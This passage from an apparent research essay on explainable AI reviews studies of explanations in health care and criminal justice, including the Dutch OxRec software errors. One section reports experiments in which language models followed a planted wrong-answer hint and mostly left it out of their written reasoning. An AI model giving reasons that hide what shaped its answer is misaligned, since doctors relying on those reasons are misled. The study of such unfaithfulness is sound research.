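An accurate but incomplete explanation can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a hospital had used the pneumonia network with a program that displayed the three largest contributions to each prediction. For a 40-year-old with asthma, the screen might have shown "low risk: age, normal blood pressure, normal temperature". All three are good reasons, and a doctor would probably have accepted them. The screen would have left out asthma because it ranked fourth.

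In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) warned against relying on explanations added to opaque models for decisions about individual patients. Drawing on that article in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) note that LIME and SHAP can show which inputs had the most influence but not what the model has learned about them, so a crude shortcut may look like medical reasoning. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued that after-the-fact explanations give doctors only the appearance of understanding, since the opaque model still makes the prediction. Popoola and Sheppard report that developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

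Defenders of these methods reply that they are useful for finding faults, even if they cannot justify an individual decision. For example, heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, drew attention to the X-ray network's use of the word "portable". A developer who sees this can cover the word on a thousand images and measure how much the predictions change, losing only an afternoon if the heat map was wrong.

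This reply is convincing for developers and auditors, who can treat an explanation as a lead and test it on many cases. But a doctor choosing a dose has one patient and no time for experiments, and a defendant usually can't run the model at all. Failing to find a flaw also doesn't prove that a model is sound. Rudin recommends using an interpretable model instead, which avoids the problem wherever one is accurate enough.

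### Reasons written by language models

When a doctor asks a language model to recommend a treatment, it can write its own explanation, often called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. The explanation reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, but the model generates it the same way as any other text. Nothing guarantees that it mentions everything that affected the answer.

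Researchers can test a model's explanation by planting an influence on its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to three commercial models from 2025: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. The researchers then added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", naming a wrong option. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%.

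Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. The researchers looked for mentions by searching the explanations for telltale phrases, so they may have missed some subtle ones, but probably not enough to change the result. It is reasonable for a model to take a hint seriously, but a doctor who reads the explanation would see only medical reasons for an answer that the hint had produced. In a hospital, a referral letter that mentions "probable migraine" might have the same effect as the hint.

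The models did better on a subtler test. Afolabi and colleagues showed them three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B, to see whether they would start to favour B. They hardly ever chose B wrongly, although earlier researchers had found that such patterns could sway language models.

Another way to test an explanation is to remove the facts a model gives as its reasons and see whether its answer changes. When Afolabi and colleagues blanked out the part of the question that a reasoning step had quoted, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. Removing a medical concept the model had cited changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

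These low figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A good doctor might give a fever, a cough and a shadow on a chest X-ray as reasons for diagnosing pneumonia, and would still diagnose it if any one of them were missing. Bolla and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Removing a concept changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and had more effect on hard questions than on easy ones. The researchers suspect that the models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards, but correct answers may simply be the ones that several clues support. Some of the paper's figures differ slightly between tables, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

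In the same experiment, two of the models, MiniMax and MedGemma, gave the same answer 94% of the time, but only about 9% of the concepts they cited were the same. Some of that gap may come from wording, since a model can describe one finding in several ways. Even so, if a hospital checks one model against another and their answers agree, that is weak evidence that they have the same reasons.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed the facts instead of removing them. They swapped "acute" for "chronic" or "mild" for "severe", reversed a finding, or altered the patient's age or sex. In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, still reasoned about the acute form and named the same drug as before.

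Across 11 models with readable reasoning, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not reflect the change to the question 72.9% of the time. This figure ranged from 26% to 96% between models. The unchanged answers were usually not mistakes. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Leaving a change out of the reasoning may sometimes have been correct too, for instance if the patient's age had no bearing on the question.

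Xu and colleagues have better evidence from two other tests. Accuracy stayed about the same when they corrupted the written reasoning and asked the model to continue from it, and when they told the model to answer without any reasoning. If the answers had depended heavily on the written steps, both changes should have lowered accuracy more. However, the 11 models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and the researchers could not examine the reasoning of the three commercial models they also tested. Larger models may depend more on what they write. All three teams used exam questions, which are tidier than a real patient's file and which many models can answer from memory.

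A doctor can still evaluate the reasons a language model gives for a recommendation, whether or not they produced it. If the model recommends a lower dose and cites poor kidney function, she can look up the test result and consult a dosing guide. If both support the lower dose, she has a good reason to prescribe it. But the explanation may not mention that a guess in the referral letter influenced the recommendation. To find that out, she would have to delete the guess, ask again, and see whether the recommendation changes.

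## Do explanations help doctors and judges decide better?

Few doctors have time to rerun a program with different inputs, so an explanation has to help someone who reads it once and then decides. To test whether explanations do this, researchers have given clinicians patient cases with advice, some of it deliberately wrong. In most of these experiments, adding reasons to the advice made little difference to how well clinicians decided. There is much less evidence about judges, and most of it is about whether they use risk scores at all.

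### What a good test needs

A test of explanations needs at least three conditions: no advice, advice alone, and advice with reasons. If doctors who get an explained recommendation do better than doctors who get no help, the recommendation alone may account for all of the improvement.

A test of explanations also has to include some wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations helped people screen for strep throat, but it used only correct advice, so anything that made participants trust the advice more would have raised their scores.

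Reasons are useful when they help a doctor tell good advice from bad, but persuasive reasons can make her accept more of both. In an invented example, a program advises her on 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient can switch from an antibiotic drip to tablets, and it is right about 80 of them. Without reasons, she accepts 80% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice. Persuasive reasons raise both figures to 95%.

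| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Persuasive reasons | 76 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 77 |
| Useful reasons | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 86 |

Persuasive reasons improve her score only because the program is usually right. If p is the share of cases the program gets right and q is the share of its advice she accepts, she decides correctly in this share of cases:

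$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Accepting more of the program's advice increases the number of decisions she gets right if the program is right more than half the time, and reduces it if the program is right less often than that. With a program that was right 40% of the time, the same persuasive reasons would reduce her correct decisions from 44 to 41 out of 100. With the better program and useful reasons, she gets 86 right, more than the program does alone.

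Researchers should measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Asking people how much they trust an explanation does not measure that. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Those who saw counterfactual explanations reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who saw LIME or a third method. But people might feel just as satisfied with reasons that were merely persuasive. The reviewers judged only eight of the 51 studies they covered to be at low risk of bias.

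Researchers also need an independent way to tell which advice is wrong. For *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), three doctors wrote six simulated sepsis cases with safe or unsafe recommendations. Other doctors who tried the cases agreed with the safety ratings 93% of the time.

Testing people in a single session can also mislead, because they change how they use software as they get used to it. Some stop checking its advice, some tire of its alerts, and some learn when to believe it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of software that advises people and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend giving the software to different users at different times and later taking it away from some of them. Taking it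 away would show whether doctors had become worse at deciding alone.

### When the advice is wrong

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that the researchers had made up to look like a program's output. One recommendation in three was wrong. For example, one was venlafaxine, a poor choice for a patient whose high blood pressure had damaged the heart.

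Five specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. Clinicians averaged 0.36 without advice, 0.38 with correct advice and 0.30 with incorrect advice. Only the drop to 0.30 was statistically significant. The imaginary program would have scored 0.67 on its own, but the clinicians who saw its advice still averaged 0.36 overall. They ignored most of the good advice and followed enough of the bad advice to cancel out the benefit.

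Jacobs and colleagues tested two explanations and a placebo. One explanation listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. The other gave rules of thumb for prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes.

None of these improved decisions when the advice was right. When it was wrong, clinicians' average score was 0.30 with no explanation, 0.33 with the rules of thumb and 0.26 with the list of facts. The list apparently did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but it may not have made that advice more harmful either. They scored significantly lower with the list than they did without any advice, but the difference between their scores with the list and with no explanation could easily be chance.

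The clinicians also could not learn how reliable the advice was, because each recommendation was presented as coming from a different program. Those who said they knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were less accurate on average, which suggests they rejected good advice as well as bad.

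In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment in which they deliberately biased some of the models. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' acute respiratory failure. They randomized whether the model's predictions came with image-based explanations, which mark the parts of a chest X-ray that the model used.

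On their own, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary AI predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed when a biased model was relying on irrelevant things, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed that should have discounted the prediction. Yet the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 lost points, and even that gain could be chance, since the margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped a little, but it is very unlikely that they fully protected clinicians from the bias.

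### Explanations that doctors barely use

Because sepsis has no agreed right dose for each patient, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 patients. For some patients, the doctor saw only the medical data. For others, the doctor also saw what colleagues had prescribed, what the AI Clinician recommended, or that recommendation with a list of the factors that had mattered most.

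The AI Clinician influenced doctors' doses about equally whether or not it explained its recommendations. Its recommendations shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and 85 with one, and shifted vasopressor doses by the same amount either way. The doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition, so they probably did not spend long on the explanations.

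The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, which is another reason to distrust questionnaires. Some complained that the listed factors made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues point out that a program may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors have missed, but an accurate explanation of such a pattern will look wrong to a doctor who expects a familiar one.

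In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals decided whether 12 invented patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. They had the usual information for every patient, and for some they also had an AI recommendation with an optional explanation. They used the explanations only 9% of the time.

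The clinicians generally recognised and ignored wrong advice. The experiment had no condition in which they saw advice without explanations, so it cannot measure what the explanations added. But clinicians who left the explanations unused in nine out of ten cases must have relied mainly on their own knowledge to spot the mistakes. The advice had the most influence when it recommended staying on intravenous treatment, perhaps because that seemed more cautious.

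Neurosurgeons gained little from explanations even when they were shown one for every scan. In another experiment from the review of medical imaging, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times: alone, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. Since the heat map always came last, some of that increase may also have come from seeing the same scans again.

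### Advice that makes doctors think again

Good decisions may depend more on how a program presents its advice than on whether it gives reasons. Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated their sepsis program on old records and also tested it with 228 American critical care doctors. They chose six complex cases in which the program was often wrong, and a panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment. Each doctor saw either a single recommended treatment, a short list of options to consider, or a short list of options to avoid. They expected the lists to let doctors think more independently.

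| Form of advice | Best treatment chosen | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| Single recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation did best and was significantly better than the options to avoid. None of the three was significantly better than no advice, although the single recommendation came close.

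Doctors who saw a single recommendation copied it fairly often, whether it was good or bad. They chose the program's preferred treatment 27% of the time with advice, up from 8% without it. Many of them adjusted poor recommendations, for example by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the vasopressor. This helped because treatments similar to the recommended one were much more likely to be the best choice than less similar ones.

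Several doctors wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Only seven doctors mentioned thinking harder, so this explanation of the result is tentative. The experiment also did not vary the reasons given for the advice, but it suggests that a doctor can get some of the benefit of a second opinion just from learning that the program disagrees with her.

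*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) looked for a way to predict which doctors would accept dangerous advice. In a simulated intensive care unit, doctors prescribed a dose before and after seeing a recommendation, and they changed it in 105 of 228 trials. The researchers found no significant link between how far a doctor's first dose was from the average and how likely the doctor was to follow an unsafe recommendation. A hospital therefore could not rely on an unusual first prescription to identify the doctors who most needed a warning.

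### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 difficult cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others received output from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

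Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the ranked list did not do significantly better than those who worked alone.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its diagnoses slightly more accurate. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with this reasoning and 15 without it. One extra correct case could raise a radiologist's score by up to 5 points, which would be most of the explanations' advantage over the bare diagnosis.

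Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning still helped. When they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. This second comparison is fairer, but it uses fewer cases and leaves out those in which the choice of format mattered most.

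The researchers' figures give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. The reasoning may have helped more by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses they would otherwise have rejected. When the first suggestion in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists still adopted it at least 63% of the time, so offering alternatives did not make them more critical.

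Newer language models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, so doctors who accept their advice are more likely to be right but get less practice at catching errors. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial in ordinary primary care. The trial found in 2026 that a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. It tested the tool as a whole, so it provides little evidence about the value of the tool's explanations. It does show that decisions can look better to reviewers without patients measurably benefiting, and none of the experiments on explanations followed real patients.

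The table compares the experiments on doctors. Unless otherwise noted, each cell gives the change in score, in percentage points, compared with doctors who had no advice. In the antidepressant rows, the scores are multiplied by 100 and the reasons are the list of facts.

| Decision | Participants | Advice alone | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidepressant, right advice | 220 clinicians | +3.7 | +4.0 |
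| Antidepressant, wrong advice | the same 220 | −5.9 | −9.5 |
| Cause of respiratory failure, ordinary model | 457 clinicians | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Cause of respiratory failure, biased model | the same 457 | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Reading brain scans | 35 neurosurgeons | +5.2 | +6.0 |
| Diagnosis from a scan and description | 101 radiologists | +5.0 | +12.2 |
| Complex sepsis cases, single recommendation | 228 doctors | +9.2 | not tested |
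| Sepsis fluids (no right answer) | 86 doctors | dose moved 90 ml/h | dose moved 85 ml/h |
| Intravenous or oral antibiotics | 42 clinicians | not tested | many decisions unchanged |

The radiologists are the only group in the table for whom researchers reported a statistically significant gain from adding reasons to advice.

### What judges do with scores they can read

Researchers have rarely given sitting judges the same risk score with and without reasons. The laboratory studies in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, mostly compare people's predictions of reoffending with those of COMPAS or a simple formula, so they don't show what a judge would do with an explanation. The best available substitute is research on courts that use published scores, where judges can see what goes into the result.

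In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, the published points system that Kentucky's courts also used, by randomly assigning whether a judge received it before ruling on a defendant's pretrial release. The assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions.

One judge is a very small sample. The judge also decided cases both with and without the assessment, so what the judge learned from the assessments could have affected decisions made without them, hiding some of the effect. Wang and Baiocchi note that the researchers tested for this carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

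A 2011 law required judges in Kentucky to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly and that judges returned to their earlier habits over time. The effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them", according to a summary of her work with the economist Jennifer Doleac in the American Judges Association's *Are There Lessons to Be Learned in Kentucky and Virginia?* (2018).

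In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, where a risk assessment recommends some low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. Judges changed their sentences in response to it, but they often departed from its recommendations in consistent ways. The researchers found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

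Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. According to *Man and machine*, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. But Stevenson and Doleac's working paper found that the largest change would have been a rise in the imprisonment of defendants under 23 relative to older ones. Judges who disregarded the tool in those cases may have been lenient because the defendants were young.

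This makes "deciding better" harder to define for a judge than for a radiologist, who is either right or wrong about whether a scan shows a tumour. A judge who gives a high-risk 19-year-old a short sentence may have misjudged the risk, or she may have judged it correctly and decided he deserved leniency. An explanation showing how much a defendant's age added to the score might lead her to depart from the score more often. A study that measured success by agreement with the tool would count those departures as failures.

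*Man and machine* cites an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Those judges could benefit from a risk score if they paid attention to it.

Explanations mostly did not help judges in Pennsylvania decide better. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) is based on interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials about the state's sentencing risk tool. Judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time".

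The judges were indifferent partly because the state's sentencing commission, after years of public criticism, had removed the most controversial parts of the tool, including the risk scores themselves. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study, the final version only encouraged judges to order more information, usually a presentence report, about people at low or high risk. None of the judges interviewed wanted to change when they ordered such reports. Their indifference is poor evidence of how judges respond to explained scores, because the tool gave them no score and little explanation.

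Defence lawyers can be just as reluctant to use predictive software. For *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, including Stevenson, gave public defenders software that predicted a client's likely sentence. The lawyers had said they wanted it, and in tests it predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

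In interviews, some lawyers said they distrusted a program because it lacked information they had. Listing the program's inputs would only have confirmed that objection. The objection was weak, since the program was more accurate than the lawyers even with less information. Showing them its past predictions next to their own would have addressed their distrust better than explaining how it worked. Other lawyers did not want to change their routines or had ethical concerns about the program's design, and an explanation could have helped with the ethical concerns at most.

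### When a person and a program do worse than the program alone

Most experiments on people and AI have involved neither judges nor doctors, but pooling all the experiments gives much more evidence. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared results using Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

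People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Including an explanation with the AI's advice made no significant difference.

The result depended on who was better at the task to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination was usually better than either, and if the AI was better, people tended to drag it down. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

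| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task can probably tell which of an AI's recommendations to reject. People who detect fake reviews little better than chance have no sound basis for overruling the AI. A specialist reading a familiar type of scan is closer to the first group, but a judge predicting reoffending may be closer to the second, since people often predict it less accurately than simple formulas do.

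The average covers very different tasks, and the results varied far more than chance would explain, so explanations could still help in some settings. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments to look for such a benefit. They suspected that participants rarely had a chance to learn. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and never told people whether they had been right.

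| | Explanations without feedback | Explanations with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with the better of person and AI (g) | −0.31 | +0.30 |
| Range of uncertainty | −0.48 to −0.11 | −0.18 to +0.48 |
| Number of results | 148 | 24 |

When participants saw explanations but not the correct answers, they and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When participants saw both explanations and correct answers, the combination tended to do better than either alone, though the results are also consistent with no benefit. Showing the correct answers made no such difference when there were no explanations. Berger and colleagues think people can use explanations to learn when the AI is reliable, but only if they find out whether its advice was right.

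Giving people feedback is a promising idea, but there is little evidence for it. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and none of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received it. Tasks that allow immediate feedback may also be easier to learn. In three experiments with detailed records, people learned to agree with a more accurate AI over time only when they had useful signals to learn from.

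### When reasons are worth reading

An explanation can make people more willing to follow advice without making them better at judging it. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people gave more weight to advice when it came with an explanation, and the explanation's quality made no difference. Simply being given reasons seems to have reassured them. Experts can also be misled. In another study they cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected a wrong AI diagnosis of a skin problem.

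Doctors also tend to prefer explanations that match what they already think. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven of the clinicians interviewed wanted explanations that fitted their own understanding of a case, and one preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". Four said a plausible explanation could support their view or make them reconsider it. A doctor who judges advice by whether its explanation is familiar will catch some absurd advice but miss errors that come with sensible reasons, as in the pneumonia example.

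Many explanations don't help the reader check the advice. In the antidepressant experiment, one explanation listed the facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation. Those facts could all be true even when the drug was a bad choice for the patient. To catch the mistake, a psychiatrist had to remember that heart disease counts against venlafaxine, and the list did not include that warning. The rules of thumb came closer to giving one, because they linked facts about the patient to types of drug. Among clinicians given wrong advice, those who saw the rules of thumb scored highest, although the difference was too small to rule out chance.

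Reasons should help more when the reader can compare them with a patient, a file or a guideline in a few seconds. A reader could catch the mistyped weight of 176 kg and the wrong answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form this way. A heat map over an X-ray takes more work because the doctor has to determine what the model detected in the highlighted area, decide whether it is relevant and estimate how much it affected the prediction.

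Feedback would be easier to provide for some decisions than for others. A radiologist can often compare a diagnosis with a later biopsy. An intensive care doctor finds out whether her patient survived, but not whether a different dose would have changed the outcome. A judge who releases a defendant may hear of a new arrest, but if she detains him, she never learns whether he would have been arrested again. The agency would have to collect outcomes for many similar people and report them to her, and even then it could measure rearrest only among people judges had released.

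The experiments tested reasons added to an opaque or imaginary model. None of those on doctors compared such a model with an equally accurate interpretable one, which is the comparison that matters most for Rudin's argument. A short points table might make errors easier to spot, or doctors might ignore it as they ignored the antibiotic explanations. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning doctors to one of the two kinds of model, planting the same errors in both sets of advice, and counting how many each group caught.

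## What have openness and secrecy done in systems already in use?

In 2018, Dutch probation officers began using the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), an interpretable risk score with a published formula. Their software calculated the score wrongly from the start, and nobody noticed until 2025. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) released in February 2026.

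Probation officers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. For each report, an officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on topics such as age, past violence, work, income and drug use. OxRec then estimates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one, within one year and within two. It rates the two-year risk of any new offence as "medium" from 30% and "high" from 50%. The software copies the results into the report automatically. Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the inspectors found 97 published court judgments that mention it.

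### A correct formula and faulty software

Researchers at Oxford built OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners and published all its weights. Models of this type calculate risk as

$$\text{risk} = 1 - S^{\,e^{x}}$$

where x is the sum of a person's weights and S is the chance that someone whose weights add up to zero commits no new offence in the period.

The inspectors found three errors in the probation service's software. The most serious was that it swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so its estimates were too high for people outside prison and too low for prisoners. It also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. For those people the two errors cancelled out, because the swap gave them the prisoners' formula.

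The third error was in the weight for drug misuse, which was 0.512 in the software and 0.571 in the published formula. On its own, this error would have lowered a drug user's calculated risk only slightly, for example from a correct 30% to about 28.6%, but that would still have been enough to change the label from "medium" to "low".

The probation service had also left out two of the original factors. It dropped migration background to avoid discrimination, and gave everybody 30.75% of that weight because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The Dutch data did not cover severe mental illness, so the software assumed that nobody had it. The officer had no way to enter the illness, so a person with psychosis got too low a score. The inspectors said the service should have had all the weights recalculated without the two factors.

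To measure the combined effect, the inspectors ran the intended and actual versions on all 2.9 million possible combinations of answers.

| Category given by the actual version | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), put wrong assessments at about a quarter of all recommendations. The report's figure was 21%, which is a share of the possible combinations in a simulation rather than of real people. The simulation gave a 70-year-old woman with several violent convictions the same weight as a young man with a typical record. The true share could therefore be higher or lower, and multiplying 21% by 43,500 would not reliably give the number of people affected each year.

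### Why it took seven years

The inspectors could see that a weight in the software was wrong because the correct one had been published in a scientific journal. But anyone with access to the software could have made the same comparison once the formula was published. Even a defence lawyer without access could have put a client's 13 answers into the formula and compared the result with the percentage in the probation report, a check that COMPAS's secrecy rules out. The software's estimate of general reoffending was typically wrong by about five percentage points, so a handful of test cases would have exposed the problem.

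Publication did not make anyone responsible for checking the tool. The service had too few software tests, and its knowledge of algorithms was spread across three organisations. No person or committee was responsible for maintaining the tool.

Outsiders read the published formula, but they were looking for other problems. In 2020, the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the score for a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity. The probation service and the minister replied that OxRec had no question about ethnicity. The inspectors later concluded that both the neighbourhood score and income were likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and that the service had not met the strict conditions for using them. Van Dijck was able to criticise the design within two years of the launch because the formula was public, but he could not have found the coding errors from it, since the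 formula itself was correct.

Comparing the predictions with what people later did might have revealed the swap without anyone reading the code. The developers had made such a comparison before the launch, using records of 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden. The coding errors came later, so they did not cause this drop. The Dutch group differed from the Swedish prisoners, and 11 of the 13 factors were defined differently. For example, the Dutch version counted volunteers and people caring for their children as employed, while the original required paid work.

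The developers also found that OxRec greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending in the Netherlands, so they lowered everyone's estimate in the same way. That improved calibration but could not improve how the tool ranked people by risk. Nobody repeated the test after the launch. With tens of thousands of cases a year, a new test would probably have shown that people outside prison reoffended less often than predicted and prisoners more often.

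### What the probation officers could see

The officers saw the percentages but not the weights, although the weights were public, so they could not tell which answers had contributed most to a high score. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, their training did not explain OxRec well enough for them to recognise when it was less reliable. An officer who knew that OxRec ignored psychosis could have taken that into account.

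Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin, which the inspectors thought could encourage automation bias. The software also prompted officers for their final rating immediately after showing them the score. The inspectors saw a risk of anchoring bias in this, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has just seen. The officers' final ratings matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. Two reasonable assessments with three categories would often agree, so that figure alone does not prove that the officers deferred to the tool. But some of the five officers the inspectors interviewed said that they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment and that it sometimes decided doubtful cases.

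The service also used three simpler tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. These add up whole-number points, and officers could see the points for each question. The inspectors found no coding errors in them. This is weak evidence that visible points prevent errors, since adding up small whole numbers is also easier to program. Seeing the points also did not make officers more likely to disagree with the result. Their final ratings matched the tools' results in 82.1% of cases, even though the officers had about six months of special training.

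### Repairing and suspending OxRec

In July 2025, the inspectors told the probation service about their first findings. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not suspend OxRec until 12 February 2026 (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). Officers still assess the risk of reoffending, but a colleague may now review their judgment in place of OxRec. In a parliamentary exchange, the government said it delayed the suspension because the service needed time to prepare new working arrangements for its many officers (Struijs and Van Bruggen, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)*, 2026).

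The government says it cannot tell whether the errors changed any advice or sentence, because nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have written with the correct score. In Coenradie and Van Bruggen (2026), *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)*, member of parliament Coenradie asked whether the government knew of anyone who had wrongly received a harsher punishment because of an algorithm, and State Secretary Van Bruggen answered that it did not. This is little reassurance if the effect cannot be traced. In most cases, the errors would also have made the score too low, not too high.

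The service intends to bring OxRec back after checking the software and examining the two disputed factors. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. Four days after the suspension, the service changed the tool's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. The entry lists the tool as "in development" and says researchers are repeating the Dutch validation. It describes the questions, cutoffs and safeguards in detail but does not mention the swapped formulas.

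### PATTERN: errors in the published points

The US federal prison system's risk tool, PATTERN, also had errors, but reviewers found them within a year because a law required a review. The First Step Act of 2018 lets federal prisoners earn time credits for taking part in programmes, which can lead to earlier release. PATTERN helps determine who qualifies. It adds up points for up to 15 factors, such as age, criminal history and behaviour in prison, and sorts people into four risk levels: minimum, low, medium and high. Only those rated minimum or low can receive the credits.

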